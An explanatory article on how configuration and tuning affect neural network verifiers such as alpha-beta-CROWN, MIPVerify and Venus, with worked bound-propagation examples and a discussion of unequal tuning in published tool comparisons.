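# Unequal configuration and tuning in comparisons of neural network verifiers

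## What does it mean to configure a neural network verifier?

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute that a network has a given property for every input in a region. The region might be all images that differ from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel. Ordinary testing runs the network on only a finite sample of inputs. Engineers want proofs that cover the whole region for networks in safety-critical uses, such as collision avoidance in aircraft.

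Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023) observed in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* that dozens of papers on neural network verification appear every year. A paper that presents a new verifier usually compares it with existing tools. These tools have dozens of options, and someone had to set each one. If someone spent weeks tuning the new tool and no time tuning the old one, part of the reported gap comes from the tuning. Judging how large that part might be requires some knowledge of what the options do. α,β-CROWN (read "alpha-beta-CROWN") is a convenient example because its developers publish their configuration files and it won VNN-COMP, the field's yearly competition, every year from 2021 to 2026.

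### The verification problem

Let N be a network that maps an input vector x to an output vector N(x). The user supplies a set φ of inputs and a set ψ of acceptable outputs. The verifier must either prove

for all x: x ∈ φ ⇒ N(x) ∈ ψ

or produce a counterexample, an x in φ whose output lies outside ψ.

The most studied case is local robustness. Take an image x₀ that the network classifies correctly as class t, and a small number ε. The set φ contains every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, meaning that no single pixel value moves by more than ε. The property holds if class t keeps the highest score throughout φ, so N_t(x) − N_j(x) > 0 for every other class j. With ten classes this makes nine statements of one form:

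f(x) > 0 for all x in a box.

The verifier therefore needs the minimum of f over the box, or a guaranteed lower bound on it. If that bound is above zero, the proof is complete.

A run ends when the verifier proves the property, refutes it with a counterexample, returns "unknown", or reaches its time limit. (The literature often writes UNSAT for "proved" and SAT for "refuted", because the verifier searches for an input that satisfies the description of a counterexample.) The time limit is part of the problem given to the verifier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines an instance as a network, a property and a timeout, and a benchmark as a set of related instances.

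A verifier is sound if it reports that a property holds only when it does, and complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a definite answer. In a survey of the methods in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, König (2025) explains that the problem is NP-complete, so all known complete algorithms can take impractically long in the worst cases. Rounding errors and bugs aside, two sound verifiers never contradict each other about whether a property holds. They differ in how many instances they leave open, and their settings can change that number.

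### Bound propagation

These networks mostly alternate linear layers with the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which they apply to each neuron separately. A verifier can handle the linear layers easily, but the ReLUs are harder because each one can be in either of two states.

Suppose the verifier already knows that a neuron's input z lies between l and u. If u ≤ 0, the ReLU outputs zero. If l ≥ 0, it outputs z unchanged. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is "unstable", and the verifier encloses the ReLU between two straight lines:

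αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α anywhere between 0 and 1.

This replacement is the relaxation. The verifier then works backwards from the output, writing f as a linear function of the last layer and substituting the lines for the ReLUs (the lower line where a neuron's coefficient is positive, the upper line where it is negative). It repeats this layer by layer until it has a linear function of the input that never exceeds f. Finding the minimum of a linear function over a box takes one line of arithmetic. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial partly by the tool's developers, put the computation needed for such a pass close to that needed for an ordinary gradient. The verifier finds the limits l and u for each inner neuron by applying the same procedure to the part of the network that feeds it.

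Every α in the allowed range gives a sound bound, but some give much tighter bounds than others, so α is the first thing to configure. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) presents CROWN, which uses a fixed rule that sets α = 1 when u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise. This rule minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, used α = u/(u − l).

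*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) dropped the fixed rule. Its method, now known as α-CROWN, adjusts every α by gradient steps to improve the bound, and moves any α that leaves the range from 0 to 1 back into it. Adjusting an α in an early layer also narrows the limits l and u in later layers, so the optimised bound can be tighter than the one a linear-programming solver finds with those limits held fixed. The optimisation takes extra time, and the user now has to choose the number of steps and the step size. Xu and colleagues used 100 steps for the first bound on a problem and 10 for each later one, and stopped early once the bound turned positive or no longer improved.

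### A worked example

One neuron is enough to show what these choices do. The task is to prove

g(z) = ReLU(z) − 0.5z + 0.1 > 0 for all z in [−1, 2].

The property is true: the smallest value of g is 0.1, at z = 0. The ReLU has a positive coefficient, so the verifier replaces it by its lower line and gets

g(z) ≥ (α − 0.5)z + 0.1.

Here l = −1 and u = 2. Since u is larger than |l|, CROWN's rule sets α = 1. The bound becomes 0.5z + 0.1, which has a minimum of −0.4 at z = −1. A negative lower bound neither proves nor disproves the property, so the verifier returns "unknown".

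Next, the verifier adjusts α. As long as α is above 0.5, the worst point stays at z = −1 and the bound equals 0.6 − α, so a gradient step of size 0.1 lowers α by 0.1 and raises the bound by 0.1.

| Choice of α | α | Lower bound on g | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN's fixed rule | 1 | −0.4 | unknown |
| Fast-Lin's fixed rule | 2/3 | about −0.07 | unknown |
| Three steps of 0.1 from CROWN's value | 0.7 | −0.1 | unknown |
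| Four steps | 0.6 | 0 | unknown |
| Five steps | 0.5 | 0.1 | proved |
| The other end of the range | 0 | −0.9 | unknown |

Running the same program on the same instance, a user who allows three steps will report that the tool cannot prove this property, while a user who allows five will report that it can.

Step size matters as much as the number of steps. MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions* lists a default α step size of 0.1 for the MATLAB interface to α,β-CROWN, the same as in the table. auto_LiRPA's *Bound Options* lists a default of 0.5 for the bounding library that the verifier uses. Starting from α = 1, a single step of 0.5 happens to reach the best value in this example, but on a real network with thousands of α's the larger step might just as well overshoot.

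### Branch and bound

Splitting the interval at z = 0 also completes the proof in the example, without any optimisation. On [−1, 0] the ReLU is zero, so g = −0.5z + 0.1, which is at least 0.1. On [0, 2] the ReLU equals z, so g = 0.5z + 0.1, which is also at least 0.1. CROWN's α = 1, which seemed to prevent a proof, therefore no longer does so once another setting permits a single split.

Branch and bound applies this idea repeatedly. The verifier keeps a list of open subproblems. In each round it takes some of them, splits each in two, bounds the parts, and removes every part with a positive bound. It stops when the list is empty, when it finds a counterexample, or when time runs out. The search depends on four choices.

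One setting determines what is split. The verifier can split the input box, or it can split a neuron into the cases z ≥ 0 and z < 0, where z is the neuron's value before activation. The computation needed to split the input box grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so this method suits networks with only a few inputs and is impractical for most image classifiers.

The branching rule determines which input or neuron to split. For input boxes, the "naive" rule in α,β-CROWN cuts the longest side. Its "smart" rule multiplies the length of each side by the size of that input's coefficient in the linear bound and cuts the side with the largest product. For a box with sides 4 and 1 and coefficients 0.1 and 2, the naive rule cuts the first side and the smart rule cuts the second. For neurons, the tool has several scoring rules, which MathWorks ranks from fast and less accurate ("babsr")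 to slow and most accurate ("fsb"), with a compromise ("kfsb") as the default. Researchers also write their own rules. For example, *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) used a new rule for the first five rounds in α,β-CROWN and then returned to fsb.

The batch size sets how many subproblems a verifier bounds in parallel on a graphics processor. Xu and colleagues used a batch size of 400 for the smallest of their three networks and 200 for the other two, on a single consumer graphics card. A good value depends on the card's memory as well as the network, so it may not suit another laboratory's machine.

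One setting is the number of gradient steps the verifier takes on each subproblem. More steps give tighter bounds, and so fewer splits, but each round takes longer. Neither very few nor very many steps is right in general.

The β in the tool's name comes from a problem with splitting neurons. Xu and colleagues give an example: f = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) on [−1, 1], with the two ReLUs as separate neurons, so f is always zero. Splitting both neurons gives the verifier four cases, including one where the first neuron is off and the second is on. No input produces that combination, but plain bound propagation doesn't detect this. It computes 0 − x over the whole of [−1, 1], gets a lower bound of −1, and never proves f ≥ 0. Xu and colleagues fixed this by calling a linear-programming solver once the list of open subproblems reached a threshold, which they set at 12,000 because of limited memory. *Beta-CROWN*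 (Wang, Zhang and Xu, 2021) introduced a fix that takes less computation. It puts the split conditions into the bound itself through additional variables, the β's, and optimises them along with the α's by gradient steps. The β's have their own step size, which is another option to set.

### Counterexample search and exact solvers

Bounds are of little use when the property is false, so α,β-CROWN usually begins with an attack. The attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from many random points in the box, moves each one in the direction that lowers f, and pulls it back whenever it leaves the box. If f drops to zero or below at any point, the verifier returns that point and stops. A failed attack doesn't prove the property, since a counterexample may still exist. The verifier then runs one pass of bound propagation without any splitting. If that pass is inconclusive, it starts branch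 and bound, using the bounds from the pass as a starting point.

*Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports that, in experiments with α,β-CROWN on four image-classification benchmarks, the PGD attack settled every false instance before branch and bound began. The attack's options include the number of steps, the number of random restarts, and its place in the order of stages. A user can also switch it off, but the slower stages must then handle false properties.

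For smaller networks there is also an exact route. A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem in which some variables must take whole-number values, and general-purpose solvers for such problems have existed for decades. To encode an unstable ReLU with output y, one adds a variable s that must be 0 or 1 and four inequalities:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·s, y ≤ z − l(1 − s).

The constraints force y = z when s = 1 and y = 0 when s = 0. The encoding is exact, but each unstable neuron adds a yes-or-no decision, so the method soon becomes too slow as networks grow. Tight values of l and u help the solver, so α,β-CROWN first computes them by bound propagation. The solver can also tighten the bounds of each inner neuron before branch and bound. *β-CROWN*, the guide to the code for the paper by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, reports that this was "quite helpful" on small fully connected networks.

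A user can decide whether to call the solver and for which of these jobs. The solver, Gurobi, is a commercial product with many parameters of its own, including time limits, thread counts and numerical tolerances. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN needs a Gurobi licence on certain benchmarks. A researcher without one cannot reproduce the developers' setup there, whatever the configuration file contains.

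### Default, tuned and authors' configurations

A configuration is the full set of option values a tool runs with. The verifier α,β-CROWN reads its configuration from a YAML file, and its developers have published many such files, often one for each network or benchmark. One is for ACAS Xu, a family of small networks with five inputs that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* reproduces this configuration, which differs considerably from the defaults of the MATLAB interface.

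| Setting | Default in the MATLAB interface | Developers' file for ACAS Xu |
|---|---|---|
| Subproblems per batch | 64 | 1,000 |
| Bounding pass before any splitting | on | off |
| Gradient steps for α | 100 | 10 |
| Gradient steps during branch and bound | 50 | 10 |
| Object of splitting | neurons | inputs |
| Branching rule | kfsb | naive |
| Place of the PGD attack | before | after |
| Random restarts of the attack | 64 | 10,000 |

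The file also starts the verifier with plain CROWN bounds. If an instance is still open after 20 seconds, the verifier switches to α-CROWN bounds and the smart branching rule, and after 80 seconds it attacks the remaining boxes. With only five inputs, it makes sense to cut the box into a great many pieces and bound each one with little computation. On a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the same file would make the verifier cut along one of 3,072 inputs at a time.

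Three kinds of configuration matter when papers compare tools.

- The *default configuration* is the set of values that a tool uses when the user changes nothing.
- A *tuned configuration* is one that somebody chose by trying out values on instances like those to be solved.
- An *authors' configuration* is one that the tool's own developers chose and published for a given benchmark.

A verifier can have more than one default for the same setting. The two default step sizes for α, 0.1 and 0.5, belong to two layers of what a user would call the same software, and MathWorks notes that its defaults vary with the algorithm the user selects. Li and colleagues give a standard time limit of 360 seconds, but an experimenter may override it.

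Tuning has a precise form. In König's notation, Θ is the set of all possible configurations, Π a set of training instances, and c(θ, π) the cost, such as running time, of configuration θ on instance π. Tuning looks for

θ* ∈ argmin over θ in Θ of Σ c(θ, π), summed over π in Π.

People configure verifiers by hand, through trial and error. Automated algorithm configuration instead uses an optimisation program, which tries configurations until its time budget runs out and then returns the best one it found. Either way, the result depends on the training instances and the budget. It also depends on skill, at least when a person chooses the configuration. Brix and colleagues warn that the parameters are numerous and interact in complex ways, so they are hard to set well without in-depth knowledge of the tool.

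A configuration from a verifier's developers is usually tuned too, by the people who know the tool best, but it is meant for a particular benchmark. MathWorks had to rescale the weights and inputs of its own copies of the ACAS Xu networks before it could use the developers' configuration file, because the file was meant for the competition's versions, which are normalised differently. CAISAR, a platform that calls several verifiers, keeps the default and benchmark-specific configurations separate by listing α,β-CROWN twice, once without a configuration file and once with a file for ACAS Xu.

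A tool's version is separate from its settings. The version is the code at a given date, and the settings are the choices that code offers. A 2021 copy of a tool lacks any method the developers added in 2024, and no setting can turn it on. α,β-CROWN has at least two versions at any one time. Ladner and colleagues list a main version and a separate competition submission, which the developers recommend only for reproducing the competition's results. Instructions for reproducing old results may also point to newer code. The guide by Wang and colleagues directs anyone repeating the experiments of the 2021 β-CROWN paper to the newer α,β-CROWN repository, with a named configuration file for each network. A paper that states only that it "compared with α,β-CROWN" therefore doesn't specify which code it ran or how it set the options.

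## How much can configuration change a verifier's results?

Changing a verifier's settings can make it several times faster on average over a benchmark. The same change can make it hundreds of times faster on one instance and so slow on another that it runs out of time. In their report on the first three years of VNN-COMP, Brix and colleagues observed that many of the most successful tools combine several modes, each with its own parameters, and that performance can vary significantly with the choice. Most of the measurements come from research on automated algorithm configuration, in which a program searches for the settings.

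### How a configurator searches

The search takes a target algorithm A, here a verifier or the solver inside it, and looks for the configuration θ that minimizes the total cost c(θ, π) over the training instances π.

Nobody can try every combination. Sixty-two yes-or-no options already allow about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ configurations, and one run of a verifier can take hours. A configurator has to learn from a small number of runs. SMAC, the program behind most of the results below, works in a loop:

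1. It runs A with some configuration on a training instance, up to a time limit, and records the cost.
2. It fits a statistical model to all the costs so far. The model is a random forest (an average over many decision trees), which can handle options whose values are names as well as numbers. For an untried configuration, it gives a predicted cost and a measure of uncertainty.
3. It chooses the next configuration by maximising a score, typically the expected improvement EI(θ) = E[max(0, c* − C(θ))]. Here c* is the lowest cost so far and C(θ) is the uncertain prediction for θ.
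4. When the budget runs out, it returns the best configuration it has found.

Suppose the best configuration so far takes 100 seconds. The model predicts 95 seconds for one candidate, with almost no uncertainty, so its expected improvement is 5 seconds. Another candidate is equally likely to take 40 or 200 seconds. Its average is worse, at 120 seconds, but it has a 50% chance of saving 60 seconds. Its expected improvement is therefore 30 seconds, so SMAC tries it next.

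When a run reaches the time limit, nobody knows how long it would have taken. The usual convention, PAR10, counts it as ten times the limit, so a few timeouts can dominate the average. If a verifier solves nine instances in 10 seconds each and times out on the tenth at 300 seconds, its PAR10 score is (90 + 3,000)/10 = 309 seconds.

### Tuning the solver inside MIPVerify and Venus

The most detailed measurements come from a 2022 study by König, Holger Hoos and Jan van Rijn (also a chapter of König's thesis). They studied two verifiers, MIPVerify and Venus, which translate the verification problem into a mixed-integer program and solve it with Gurobi. The developers of both tools had improved the translation and the way the search is pruned, but left Gurobi at its default settings.

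The three researchers selected 62 Gurobi parameters that affect speed. Some are choices from a list, such as five pricing rules for the simplex method, and others can take any non-negative value. The researchers fixed the number of threads at one, since Gurobi generally uses every core by default. Venus normally adds its own cuts, which are extra inequalities that shrink the search, and when it does, it disables several of Gurobi's cut parameters. The researchers turned Venus's cuts off so that SMAC could tune the full set.

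They used two networks that classify handwritten digits from MNIST. One, SDPdMLPA, came from work on training robust networks and is hard to verify. The other, mnistnet, came from the Venus repository and is easier. For each verifier and network, they set aside 184 instances, half for training and half for validation. They also tuned Venus on 20 instances from ACAS Xu. MIPVerify's default configuration timed out on more than 80% of the ACAS Xu instances, and so did every configuration that SMAC tried on them. When every configuration times out, a configurator like SMAC can't rank them.

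### Why one configuration was not enough

König reports that SMAC on its own found no single configuration that significantly improved mean CPU time (processor time summed over all cores) over the default. One configuration solved an instance 500 times faster than the default but timed out on another instance that the default could solve.

A configuration can score badly on its own but still help when run alongside the default. Suppose there are two instances, each with a limit of 38,400 CPU seconds. The default configuration solves instance A in 15,000 seconds and instance B in 5,000, an average of 10,000. A new configuration solves A in 30 seconds, a 500-fold gain, but times out on B. PAR10 counts a timeout as ten times the limit, so the new configuration scores (30 + 384,000)/2, or about 192,000, and a configurator that selects a single configuration will reject it. If both configurations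 run in parallel on two cores and stop as soon as one has an answer, A takes 60 CPU seconds and B takes 10,000. The average falls to 5,030, even though the CPU time for B doubles.

A set of configurations that complement each other in this way is a portfolio. The researchers built theirs with Hydra, a method that adds one configuration at a time. Let P be the portfolio so far and c(P, π) the cost of its best member on instance π. Hydra has the configurator score each candidate θ by

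min{c(θ, π), c(P, π)}

instead of by c(θ, π). A candidate gains credit wherever it beats the portfolio and loses nothing where it does worse, because another member will handle those instances. In the example, the new configuration would now score well for its result on A.

The researchers ran Hydra for four rounds, with two 24-hour SMAC runs in each, so each portfolio took 192 hours of search before validation. They discarded any configuration that hadn't helped on the validation instances. In the tests, a portfolio of four configurations ran on four cores for at most 9,600 seconds, which gave it the same limit of 38,400 CPU seconds as the default configuration on one core.

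Tuning a single configuration works when the instances are homogeneous, meaning that settings which suit some of them also suit the rest. Results with another solver, SCIP, also suggest that verification instances are often not homogeneous. *Adaptive Cut Selection in Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2022) used SMAC to tune how SCIP chooses its cuts. For neural network verification, it concluded that a rule like SCIP's default was probably the best choice if one fixed rule had to serve every instance.

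### How large the gains were

The scores below are PAR10 averages over the instances that at least one of the compared setups solved.

| Verifier and benchmark | Baseline | Baseline score (CPU s) | Portfolio score (CPU s) | Gain | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, SDPdMLPA | default, 32 cores | 39,772 | 8,478 | 4.7× | 21.29% → 14.96% |
| MIPVerify, SDPdMLPA | default, 1 core | 20,117 | 8,478 | 2.4× | 17.66% → 14.96% |
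| MIPVerify, mnistnet | default, 1 core | 2,969 | 1,844 | 1.6× | 1.57% → 1.38% |
| Venus, SDPdMLPA | default | 6,534 | 636 | 10.3× | 9.76% → 6.10% |
| Venus, mnistnet | authors' configuration, Gurobi at default | 1,975 | 272 | 7.3× | 1.63% → 0.58% |
| Venus, ACAS Xu | authors' configuration, Gurobi at default | 1,314 | 443 | 3.0× | 1.75% → 1.17% |

König gives 4.7 and 10.3 as the headline figures for the two tools. The 4.7 compares the portfolio with MIPVerify running Gurobi on all 32 cores, as MIPVerify's developers had used it. Limiting the default to one core nearly halves its score, so the portfolio accounts for a factor of about 2.4 and the thread setting for a factor of about two. The two defaults had the same CPU budget, but the wait could be up to 20 minutes on 32 cores and more than ten hours on one. A user who needs an answer within 20 minutes might well prefer the 32-core setup,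 even though it scores worse in the table.

The 10.3-fold gain for Venus depends heavily on the tenfold penalty for timeouts. The default timed out on 379 SDPdMLPA instances that the portfolio solved, and each timeout added 144,000 seconds to its total. These penalties account for about 5,800 seconds of its 6,534-second average over the roughly 9,400 instances that at least one setup solved. If each timeout is counted as the time limit itself, the averages fall to roughly 1,310 seconds for the default and 430 for the portfolio, and the gain is about threefold. On ACAS Xu, the portfolio solved only one instance that the baseline didn't. The penalty for that instance accounts for about 850 seconds of the baseline's 1,314-second average, and without the tenfold penalty the gain shrinks from 3.0 to about 1.2.

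The penalty is reasonable because an instance unsolved at the time limit might take far longer, but it makes the factors reflect both speed and the number of instances solved. The timeout counts are easier to interpret. With Venus on SDPdMLPA, the portfolio solved 379 instances that the default did not, while the default solved 15 that the portfolio did not. With MIPVerify on mnistnet, the corresponding numbers were 44 and 25, so the case for the tuned version is much weaker.

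The portfolio for Venus changed Gurobi's settings and also turned off Venus's own cuts. The baseline on mnistnet and ACAS Xu used the settings that Venus's developers had reported for those benchmarks. The study reports no run with the cuts off and Gurobi at its default settings, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from Gurobi's settings. Even so, Venus had room for a large gain after its developers had tuned it, in a component whose settings they hadn't changed.

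### Tuning the whole verifier

The 2022 study left the verifiers' own options for later work. König names α,β-CROWN as a natural next target because its user has to choose many settings, from the bounding method to the number of branches. The programme for the May 2026 workshop of COSEAL, a research network for algorithm configuration and selection, lists a poster by Konstantin Kaulen and Hoos called *Automated Algorithm Configuration for Neural Network Robustness Verification* (COSEAL, 2026).

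In the earlier *Auto-Verify*, Spek (2023) built a framework that installs four verifiers (α,β-CROWN, nnenum, VeriNet and Oval-BaB), runs them through one interface, and lets SMAC and Hydra tune them. Spek had to work out the configuration spaces largely by hand, because the tools' documentation rarely gave the valid range of an option. The spaces had 14 options for α,β-CROWN, 24 for nnenum, 25 for VeriNet and 40 for Oval-BaB, plus rules about how options combine. For example, the mode of α,β-CROWN's attack matters only if the attack is switched on. The rules didn't catch every problem, and when Spek ran random α,β-CROWN configurations on random MNIST instances, 30% of the runs ended in an undefined error.

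For each of three benchmarks, Spek gave Hydra 24 hours to build a portfolio of tools with default settings and another 24 hours to build a portfolio of tuned tools. The second benchmark uses networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and the third uses networks with a "two-level lattice" (TLL) structure. The times below are total wall-clock seconds, with timeouts in brackets.

| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN alone | Portfolio of defaults | Portfolio of tuned tools |
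|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2,500 instances | 55,210 (99) | 36,929 (92) | 40,024 (104) |
| CIFAR-10, 3,300 instances | 168,240 (482) | 152,958 (430) | 265,894 (808) |
| TLL, 32 instances | 6,213 (10) | 6,188 (10) | 6,169 (10) |

Combining different tools at their defaults gave a speed-up of up to 1.5 times over the best single tool. Tuning them made the results worse on MNIST and much worse on CIFAR-10. Spek attributes this to long running times, mixed instances and crashes. The time budget was certainly small. α,β-CROWN takes almost two days for one pass over the CIFAR-10 instances, and Hydra had one day to compare many configurations of several tools. With so little time, a configurator has to test each configuration on a few instances, which may not resemble the rest.

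A software bug may be a simpler explanation. Cotino (2025), in *Investigating the effectiveness of complementary NNENUM portfolios for neural network verification*, found that Auto-Verify failed to pass on the tuned settings when it ran a portfolio, so every tool ran with its default settings. If Spek's runs had the same bug, the "tuned" portfolios differed from the default ones only in which tools they contained. The tuned CIFAR-10 portfolio fits this explanation. It contained two configurations of α,β-CROWN, which were fastest on 49.4% and 47.0% of the solved instances, about the split expected from two identical copies. It also lacked Oval-BaB, which had been the fastest tool on 34% of the solved instances in the default portfolio.

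Cotino fixed the bug and tuned nnenum alone on MNIST networks, with one to three configurations per portfolio and between 8 and 512 training instances. The default configuration had a PAR10 score of 339 seconds, and every tuned portfolio did worse on the same benchmark, with scores from 346 to 624. The tuned portfolios did worse even on the instances used for tuning, so poor generalisation can't be the main cause. Cotino suspects a remaining fault in the implementation of Hydra. The thesis also prints identical results for one-configuration and two-configuration portfolios at three training sizes, which is another reason for caution about the exact numbers. These experiments show that automated tuning can fail, but they give little evidence of how much good tuning could improve nnenum or α,β-CROWN.

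### Tuning for a single instance

A configurator can also tune a verifier separately for each instance. König, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks* for networks that use S-shaped functions such as the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) instead of the ReLU. As with the ReLU, the verifier must choose two straight lines that enclose the function.

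For a sigmoid neuron whose input z lies between −2 and 2, the verifier can use a tangent to the curve at some positive point d as the upper line, as long as the line stays above the curve all the way to z = −2. The tangent at d = 0.5 is invalid because its value at z = −2 is about 0.03, while the sigmoid's is about 0.12. The method then multiplies d by a fixed number and tries again. With a multiplier of 2, it tries d = 1, which is valid. With a multiplier of 1.5, it tries 0.75, which is still invalid, and then stops at 1.125.

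Standard CROWN finds its tangent points by binary search. The tuned search has only two parameters, a starting point and a multiplier, which all neurons in the network share. To maximize the lower bound on the network's output, SMAC searched starting points from 0.01 to 2 and multipliers from 1.01 to 3. Compared with the best existing method, the tuned search improved the average lower bound by 25% on average across several benchmarks, and it proved some previously unsolved instances.

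A 25% better bound produces new proofs only for instances whose bounds were already close to zero. Moving a bound from −0.4 to −0.3, for example, is a 25% improvement, but the answer is still "unknown". Tuning of this kind can't overfit in the usual sense. Every line the method accepts is valid, so a positive bound is a proof no matter how many settings SMAC tried first. However, the search has to run again for each new instance, and a fair timing has to include it.

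### Do gains carry over to other benchmarks?

Within one benchmark, settings tuned on a small sample of images can help on thousands of others, for the same network and perturbation size. König and two co-authors tuned on 184 MNIST instances per network and measured the gains on a set of 10,000. The published counts appear to include the tuning instances, but these make up less than 2% of the total.

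The study doesn't test whether the portfolios would help on another network. Each benchmark had its own portfolio, and the researchers report no run of the SDPdMLPA portfolio on mnistnet or the reverse. ACAS Xu, with 45 networks, comes closest to such a test, but most of the gain there is due to one instance. The gain also varied widely, from 1.6 to 4.7 times for MIPVerify and from 3.0 to 10.3 times for Venus, so the gain on one benchmark is a poor predictor of the gain on another.

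Tool developers don't seem to expect settings to transfer from one benchmark to another. Spek notes that all of the four tools in Auto-Verify except nnenum used a different configuration for each VNN-COMP benchmark, and that α,β-CROWN sometimes used several for a single benchmark.

More tuning can also make results on new instances worse, even while the score on the validation data keeps improving. Machine-learning researchers call this overtuning. In an abstract for the COSEAL workshop, Sietse Schröder and colleagues report preliminary results in which some countermeasures helped where overtuning was most pronounced, such as with small datasets, but could do harm where there was little overtuning. Their experiments were on prediction from tabular data, not verification, but a verifier tuned on 20 instances faces a similar risk.

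Tuning verifiers for a benchmark may also make them complement each other less. In a large comparison, König found that verifiers often complement each other, with each solving instances that others miss. In a later set of experiments, the tools complemented each other too little for a portfolio to be worthwhile, and König suggests this may be because each one ran with a configuration made for the benchmark. If so, two tools that solve different instances at their default settings can solve mostly the same ones once both are tuned.

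## In what ways do papers put competing tools at a disadvantage?

Suppose a new verifier and an existing one, the baseline, run on the same 100 instances. At their default configurations, the new tool solves 60 and the baseline solves 55. After someone spends equal effort tuning each, the new tool solves 78 and the baseline solves 82.

| | Default | Tuned | Gain from tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tool | 60 | 78 | 18 |
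| Baseline | 55 | 82 | 27 |

If researchers tune only their own tool, they will report that it solves 78 instances and the competing tool solves 55. Tuning accounts for 18 of the 23 instances in that lead, and the new tool leads by the other 5 when both tools use default settings. When both are tuned, the new tool solves 4 fewer instances than its competitor.

Researchers can easily measure how their own tool performs at its default settings. Measuring how well a competing tool performs when tuned takes more work, because someone has to learn and tune a program that other people wrote. Without that second measurement, a reader can't tell which tool is better when both are well tuned.

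A comparison has a tuning asymmetry when one tool received more or better tuning than the other. A baseline can also solve fewer instances because the experimenters ran an old version, switched off a component, or used a machine that didn't suit it. Many papers disclose these choices, and some of the choices are reasonable.

### Outdated versions

Wang and colleagues presented β-CROWN at a workshop in 2021 and reported in the abstract that it was at least three times faster than the winners of VNN-COMP 2020. Their later conference paper gives average times for 100 properties on each of three CIFAR-10 networks, with a limit of one hour per property. The table below shows four of the tools.

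| Tool | Base (s) | Wide (s) | Deep (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERAN, 2020 competition entry | 806 | 632 | 546 |
| OVAL, 2020 competition entry | 662 | 280 | 95 |
| BaDNB, 2021 | 309 | 166 | 10.5 |
| β-CROWN | 118 | 78 | 5.7 |

β-CROWN was 3.6 to 17 times faster than OVAL, but only 1.8 to 2.6 times faster than BaDNB. OVAL and BaDNB use the same bounding method. OVAL chose which neuron to split with a trained neural network, whereas BaDNB used the newer FSB rule, as β-CROWN did in this table. Much of the lead over the 2020 entry therefore disappears against a 2021 tool built on the same bounds.

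The 2020 winners were natural tools for a 2021 workshop paper to compare against, since VNN-COMP 2020 was the first competition. Wang and colleagues describe BaDNB as concurrent work, and they included it in the conference paper. The workshop paper's claim misleads only readers who assume the 2020 winners were the best tools available.

Old code can also enter a comparison through an abandoned repository. β-CROWN's own repository now holds only the guide by Wang and colleagues, whose commands download α,β-CROWN without specifying a commit (a saved state of the code), so the version a user gets depends on the date. A surviving 2021 copy lacks the cutting planes that Ladner and colleagues list among the components of the 2026 version. Such a copy is the right choice for studying the 2021 algorithm, but it poorly represents α,β-CROWN in a 2026 results table.

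A paper can also put a tool at a disadvantage by using its competition branch. An experimenter might reasonably download the submission that won VNN-COMP 2026 and run it on new networks, although its developers recommend it only for reproducing the competition.

Papers differ in how precisely they identify the code they ran. Wang and colleagues give the commit and release date (4 June 2021) for PRIMA, one of their competitors, so anyone can retrieve the same program. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* says only that it starts from the most recent version of the verifier Marabou, a description that becomes harder to interpret with every new release. This matters less here because the paper compares branching rules inside one copy of Marabou, so an old copy would disadvantage every rule.

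### Default settings on an unfamiliar benchmark

Developers choose defaults without knowing which networks users will verify. For example, a user who runs α,β-CROWN on ACAS Xu with the defaults of its MATLAB interface does not use input splitting, which the developers turn on in their own configuration file.

*PEREGRINN* (Khedr, Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) compares a new verifier, PeregriNN, with four existing ones on 300 instances. These cover three fully connected MNIST networks, with 512, 1,024 and 1,536 ReLUs, each tested on 50 images at two perturbation sizes.

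| Tool | Configuration | Solved within 300 s |
|---|---|---|
| PeregriNN | full version | 206 |
| nnenum | adversarial search off | 172 |
| Venus | five options set by hand | 159 |
| Neurify | default, one thread | 149 |
| Marabou | default, one thread | 125 |

Khedr and colleagues list the five values they used for Venus but don't say how they chose them. The values could be the developers' recommendations or the result of trials on these networks. Marabou and Neurify ran with their default settings, except for the thread count. We can't tell how well those defaults suited the networks, because neither tool was run in a second configuration.

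A more recent case is *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025), which introduced Oliva, a branch-and-bound verifier that first visits the subproblems most likely to contain a counterexample. Its developers ran α,β-CROWN with its default branch-and-bound settings and the kFSB branching rule. They ran NeuralSAT, another branch-and-bound verifier, with its default framework, a neuron stability setting and an initial random attack.

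The greedy version of Oliva solved 539 of 690 instances on five networks, while NeuralSAT solved 343 and α,β-CROWN solved 307. The experimenters had picked each perturbation size by a search with their own simple baseline, to avoid problems that needed no splitting, so no existing configuration file could have been tuned for exactly these instances. But files for similar networks did exist. Three of the five networks were the base, wide and deep CIFAR-10 models from the OVAL21 benchmark, and the guide by Wang and colleagues names a separate file for each of the base, wide and deep models in the 2020 competition. It is unknown how much those files would have helped.

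Running competing tools with their default settings is legitimate when a comparison measures what a new user gets without tuning. The new tool should then also use a single configuration for all networks, as Oliva does in its overall comparison, with one set of values for its three main parameters. Defaults are also hard to avoid when a baseline's developers have published no settings for similar networks.

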